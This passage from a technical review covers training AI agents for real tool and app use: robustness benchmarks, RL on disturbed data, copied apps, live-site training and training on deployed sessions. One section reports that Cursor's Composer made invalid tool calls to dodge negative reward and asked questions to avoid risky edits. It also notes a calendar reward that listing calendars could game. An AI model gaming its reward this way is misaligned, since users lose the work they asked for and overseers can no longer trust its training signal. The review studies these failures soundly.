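Zhou and colleagues classify misleading tool descriptions under reward, because cost and speed affect how good a choice of tool is. But the agent reads these descriptions, so they are also part of its observations. Models cope with badly written text but struggle with text that points to the wrong tool. They often chose a tool whose name suggested that it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost. The results therefore don't show that models cope well with bad observations in general.

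Larger models did not reliably score higher after a tool error. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter model scored 78% on undisturbed tasks, compared with 71% for its 8-billion-parameter model, but after a tool error the larger model scored 38% and the smaller one 42%. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both scored about 38% after a tool error, while Qwen3-14B scored 50%.

Which disturbances do the most harm also depends on how the agent perceives the system. The eight agents in *AndroidReality* worked from screenshots, and their overall success rates fell by 13 to 36 points. Changes to the screen's appearance, such as larger text or a different orientation, caused the largest and most consistent losses. Agents kept tapping where a button would have been in the usual layout. These taps miss when the button has moved, whereas an agent that reads text can ignore a typing error.

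Pop-ups lowered the phone agents' scores by 2 to 30 points, depending on the agent. Some agents closed the pop-up and continued, while others worked through its dialogs as if they were part of the task. Even after closing a pop-up, agents sometimes failed tasks they had solved without the interruption.

### Training with deliberate disturbances

Domain randomization randomly varies the training environment so that real conditions fall within the range the agent has seen in training. Zhou and colleagues applied it to an existing recipe that trains Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 4,000 tool-calling examples. They replaced the clean examples with versions containing noisy text, confusing extra tools or misleading descriptions. They left out tool errors because the examples are fixed texts, and tool errors appear only when a tool runs.

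The table gives accuracy (%), calculated from the published scores and losses:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Undisturbed | Misleading descriptions | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| SFT, clean examples | 59.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| RL, clean examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| RL, half of the examples disturbed | 65.8 | 29.4 | 42.6 |
| RL, all examples disturbed | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

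Tool errors lowered the model's score by 31.5 points after RL on clean examples and by 23.1 points after RL on disturbed ones. The drop was 27% smaller even though the disturbed examples included no tool errors, and training on them did not lower the score on undisturbed tasks.

Tool errors lowered the untrained model's score by only 23.7 points, so RL on clean examples seems to have made the model more fragile. The disturbed examples mostly prevented that. After a tool error, the model trained on disturbed examples scored about 4 points above the untrained one, which is a small difference for a test built on 199 tasks. SFT on clean examples did far more harm and left the model almost unable to recover.

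Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence. After RL on clean examples, the model failed 808 of the 1,194 tests with tool errors. In 380 of those failures it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later. After RL on disturbed examples, it failed 702 tests and made no second call in about 240 of them. It gave up about 140 fewer times, and made about 34 more wrong calls and 106 more correct ones. These counts fit the explanation, but they don't show why disturbed text would make a model more persistent.

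Persistence can also do damage in a stateful system. If a booking request times out, the airline may still have recorded the booking, and retrying may buy another ticket. AgentRobustBench can't detect this because it scores a single call and stores no bookings. It also gives full credit for repeating a correct call after an authorisation error, even though a careful agent might stop and ask. OpenAI lists persistence as one of the causes of its July 2026 incident, so a builder shouldn't reward retries without checking their effects.

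All 199 tasks in the experiment involve a single turn, and the only model trained this way has 3 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a large model on long tasks.

Training on the expected disturbance also works better than relying on transfer from other disturbances. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on noisy text and confusing tools, accuracy with misleading descriptions rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included misleading descriptions in a training set of the same size, it reached 30.3%. Applying this to tool errors would require an environment that returns errors during rollouts and a verifier that detects duplicate bookings. *ToolGym* (2026) provides part of this, with 5,571 live tools and a controller designed to make some of them fail.

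### Copies of real apps

Builders copy apps because they can't control the originals. A verifier would need to read balances and orders stored on a company's servers, which the builder can't reset or run in many identical copies. Some actions, such as payments, can't be undone. Companies may also refuse to take part. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site.

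Many copies are poor. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that everyone has a model "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", that is, write the site with little checking. The researcher still saw good reasons to use copies.

Microsoft's method requires more human work for each copy of an app. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) record people using the original app and give the recordings to a coding agent, which writes the pages, server and database. The first version usually has dead buttons and inconsistent state changes. People review it and the agent repairs it, typically three to five times, until the copy behaves as the original did in the recordings. The copy can still lack behaviour that nobody recorded.

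To test whether training in copies carries over, Awadallah and colleagues built copies of four public websites and then tested the agents on the live sites. The table shows success rates (%):

| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Allrecipes | Apple | Hugging Face | GitHub | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small amount of data from other sites | 87.5 | 68.8 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| The same, plus rollouts in the four copies | 92.5 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
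| The full training mixture | 96.7 | 85.4 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 89.8 |

The copies helped on all four sites, although they had different layouts from the originals and lacked their advertisements and delays. But the second model also trained on more data than the first, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from training on copies of these sites. The experiment used SFT on rollouts from a stronger model. RL would have given the agent more opportunity to exploit faults in the copies.

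Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, did use RL. Their environment imitates an Android phone with 28 apps inside a web browser, and they trained a 4-billion-parameter model in it with GRPO for just ten steps. They then ran 59 of the test tasks on a real phone with the real apps:

| | Simulated phone | Real phone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 32.2% | 1.7 points |
| After training | 76.7% | 72.9% | 3.8 points |
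| Gain | 42.8 points | 40.7 points | |

On the real phone, the agent kept 95.1% of the gain. The gap between the training environment and the phone more than doubled during training, but that matters little compared with a gain of 40.7 points.

The 95.1% applies only to a selected set of tasks. Wu and colleagues started with 256, left out 189 that both versions of the model nearly always failed in the simulator, and then removed eight more that they couldn't run safely or equivalently on the real phone. Across all 256 tasks, training raised the simulated success rate only from 9.4% to 22.2%. Each model had only one attempt per task on the real phone. Wu and colleagues call the result an existence proof, which seems right.

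Each copy of the simulated phone needs about 400 MB of memory and starts in about 3 seconds, while an AndroidWorld emulator needs about 4.5 GB and takes about 78 seconds to start.

An accurate copy of a real system can still prepare an agent badly if the instructions are unrealistic. Turing's Calendar Gym, mentioned earlier, shows how much the instructions can matter. *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (Turing, 2026) describes more than 25 tools modelled on Google Calendar, with access rules that determine who can see or change each calendar. Code then checks the database, for example to confirm that Alice may now edit Bob's project calendar.

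The Agentic AI Foundation reported a fall in success from about 90% to about 40%, caused only by describing the calendars instead of giving their identifiers. Few users know a calendar's identifier, so a builder who tested only with identifiers would greatly overestimate how useful the agent was.

The ordinary wording is also better for training. If every task had the average success rate, 43% of GRPO groups of eight would have identical outcomes at 90% success, compared with about 2% at 40% success.

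Calendar Gym can also illustrate the reward gap. Turing's post includes a sample reward function that gives 1 point for a successful tool call, whether or not the call helps the user. An agent trained on that function alone could get reward by listing calendars. The database checks measure something much closer to what a user wants.

### Training on the real service

Training on the real service removes the differences between a copy and its original. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on live websites. The model first learned to imitate 412 successful rollouts and then trained on about 2,200 tasks with GRPO. It reached 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, and 74.1% on the older benchmark WebVoyager.

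Microsoft's 4-billion-parameter Fara model, trained with SFT on a mixture of live sites and copies, scored 57.3% and 80.8% on the same benchmarks. Each model scored higher on one benchmark. They also started from different base models, and the websites may have changed between tests, so we can't tell from these scores which kind of training is better.

Training on live websites can be cheaper than training on copies. Yang and colleagues needed 43,200 verdicts from GPT-4.1 to judge the rollouts in each training run, which cost about $545. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that performed as well and avoided this expense. Barber and Denain put the cost of copying a website at about $20,000, although the $545 doesn't include browsers or training hardware.

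Live websites make the reward less reliable. An outsider usually can't check a company's database, so a model has to judge success from screenshots and the agent's actions. Wu and colleagues manually reviewed 118 runs on a real phone and found that Qwen3.6-Plus had misjudged 12. GPT-5.4 also made 12 mistakes, some of them on different runs.

Websites change, fail and block automated visitors. Yang and colleagues retried failed page loads, recorded whether the website or the model caused each failure, and removed tasks on unstable sites. *WebGym* (2026), another system for training on live sites, keeps a list of sites that block the agent. These measures make training possible, but they also remove some difficulties the agent will meet in use.

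The biggest restriction in live training is on actions that change a site's state. Awadallah and colleagues collect most of their data on live sites, but they discard a rollout if the agent asks its simulated user to approve a purchase, a new account or a public post. A live shop also cannot be reset after an order, which rules out the repeated attempts that GRPO needs. Live training therefore works well for searching and reading but poorly for the stateful tasks that copies of sites were built to allow.

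### Learning from deployed use

A company whose agent already has many users can train it on what those users do. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for regressions and can release it within about five hours. The main advantage is that real people replace the simulated user, which Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part of a coding environment to build.

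In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits remained in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but they were measured on users' actual work, so no further test is needed to show that they transfer to real use.

Deployed agents also learn to exploit the reward. Cursor at first left invalid tool calls out of the training data for its agent, Composer. Composer learned to make an invalid call when a task was likely to go badly, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. It also had to change the reward when the agent began asking questions to avoid risky edits.

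Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want their work done will notice. This is plausible for a bad edit on the screen but less convincing for silent damage, such as an overwritten invoice that nobody looks for until the following year. The user may accept the work within the hour, and training would then reinforce the action that destroyed the file. The mistake would also have harmed a customer, which would not happen in a copy of the system.

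Most developers would also find the method hard to apply. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that the company training a model usually can't access its users' systems, and that those systems return text such as error messages instead of a numerical reward. Users also normally make a request only once, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare. The method in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) adds seven internal rollouts for each task. The paper also tests general knowledge, mathematics and programming, because an assistant that improves at its users' tasks shouldn't get worse at others.

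### Does more realism always train better agents?

Training can help agents on systems that their training environment doesn't fully reproduce. MobileGym leaves out live recommendations, fraud checks and sudden delays, but nearly all of the measured gain from training in it carried over to a real phone. In the SimSAT experiments, agents trained on data from invented apps also improved on unfamiliar ones. *DynaWeb* (2026) trains a web agent partly against a learned model of how websites respond. Its agent scored higher on 10 of 13 live websites than WebRL's, which had practised on working copies of websites, and lower on two. The methods differ in other ways, but practising against a model's predictions evidently didn't prevent the agent from succeeding on live sites.

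A training environment's correctness may matter more than its resemblance to a real system. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compares RL in unchecked synthetic websites with a method that uses checked ones. The method's success rates were 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 percentage points higher on three outside benchmarks, but it also changed the reward, so the checks may not account for the whole gain. The benchmarks are also artificial websites, and the gains were largest on the two that most resembled the training tasks.

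Builders also have to divide their budget between realism and variety. Lee and colleagues argue that copying a few apps is manageable, but that covering many requires a massive engineering effort. At the prices reported earlier, one detailed copy of Slack costs as much as about 500,000 generated AWM environments. A builder who wants an agent to handle unfamiliar apps could get a great deal of variety by spending that money on generated environments instead. If the agent will work mainly in Slack, the copy is easier to justify.

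Some realistic features make training worse, such as random network failures that cause a correct rollout to lose its reward. The same failures are useful if the agent sees the error, has time to recover and is rewarded for the final state.

The evidence therefore favours realism in the features that determine which action is right. An agent that books flights needs accurate fare rules, realistic errors and requests phrased the way customers phrase them. If it works through tool calls, it can probably do without the airline's exact colours, but an agent that works from screenshots needs practice with different layouts. Where the real system allows safe tests, a builder can find missing features by running the trained agent there and looking for the first step where the outcome differs from that in the training environment. The differences worth removing are those that make the agent fail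 tasks it completes in training.
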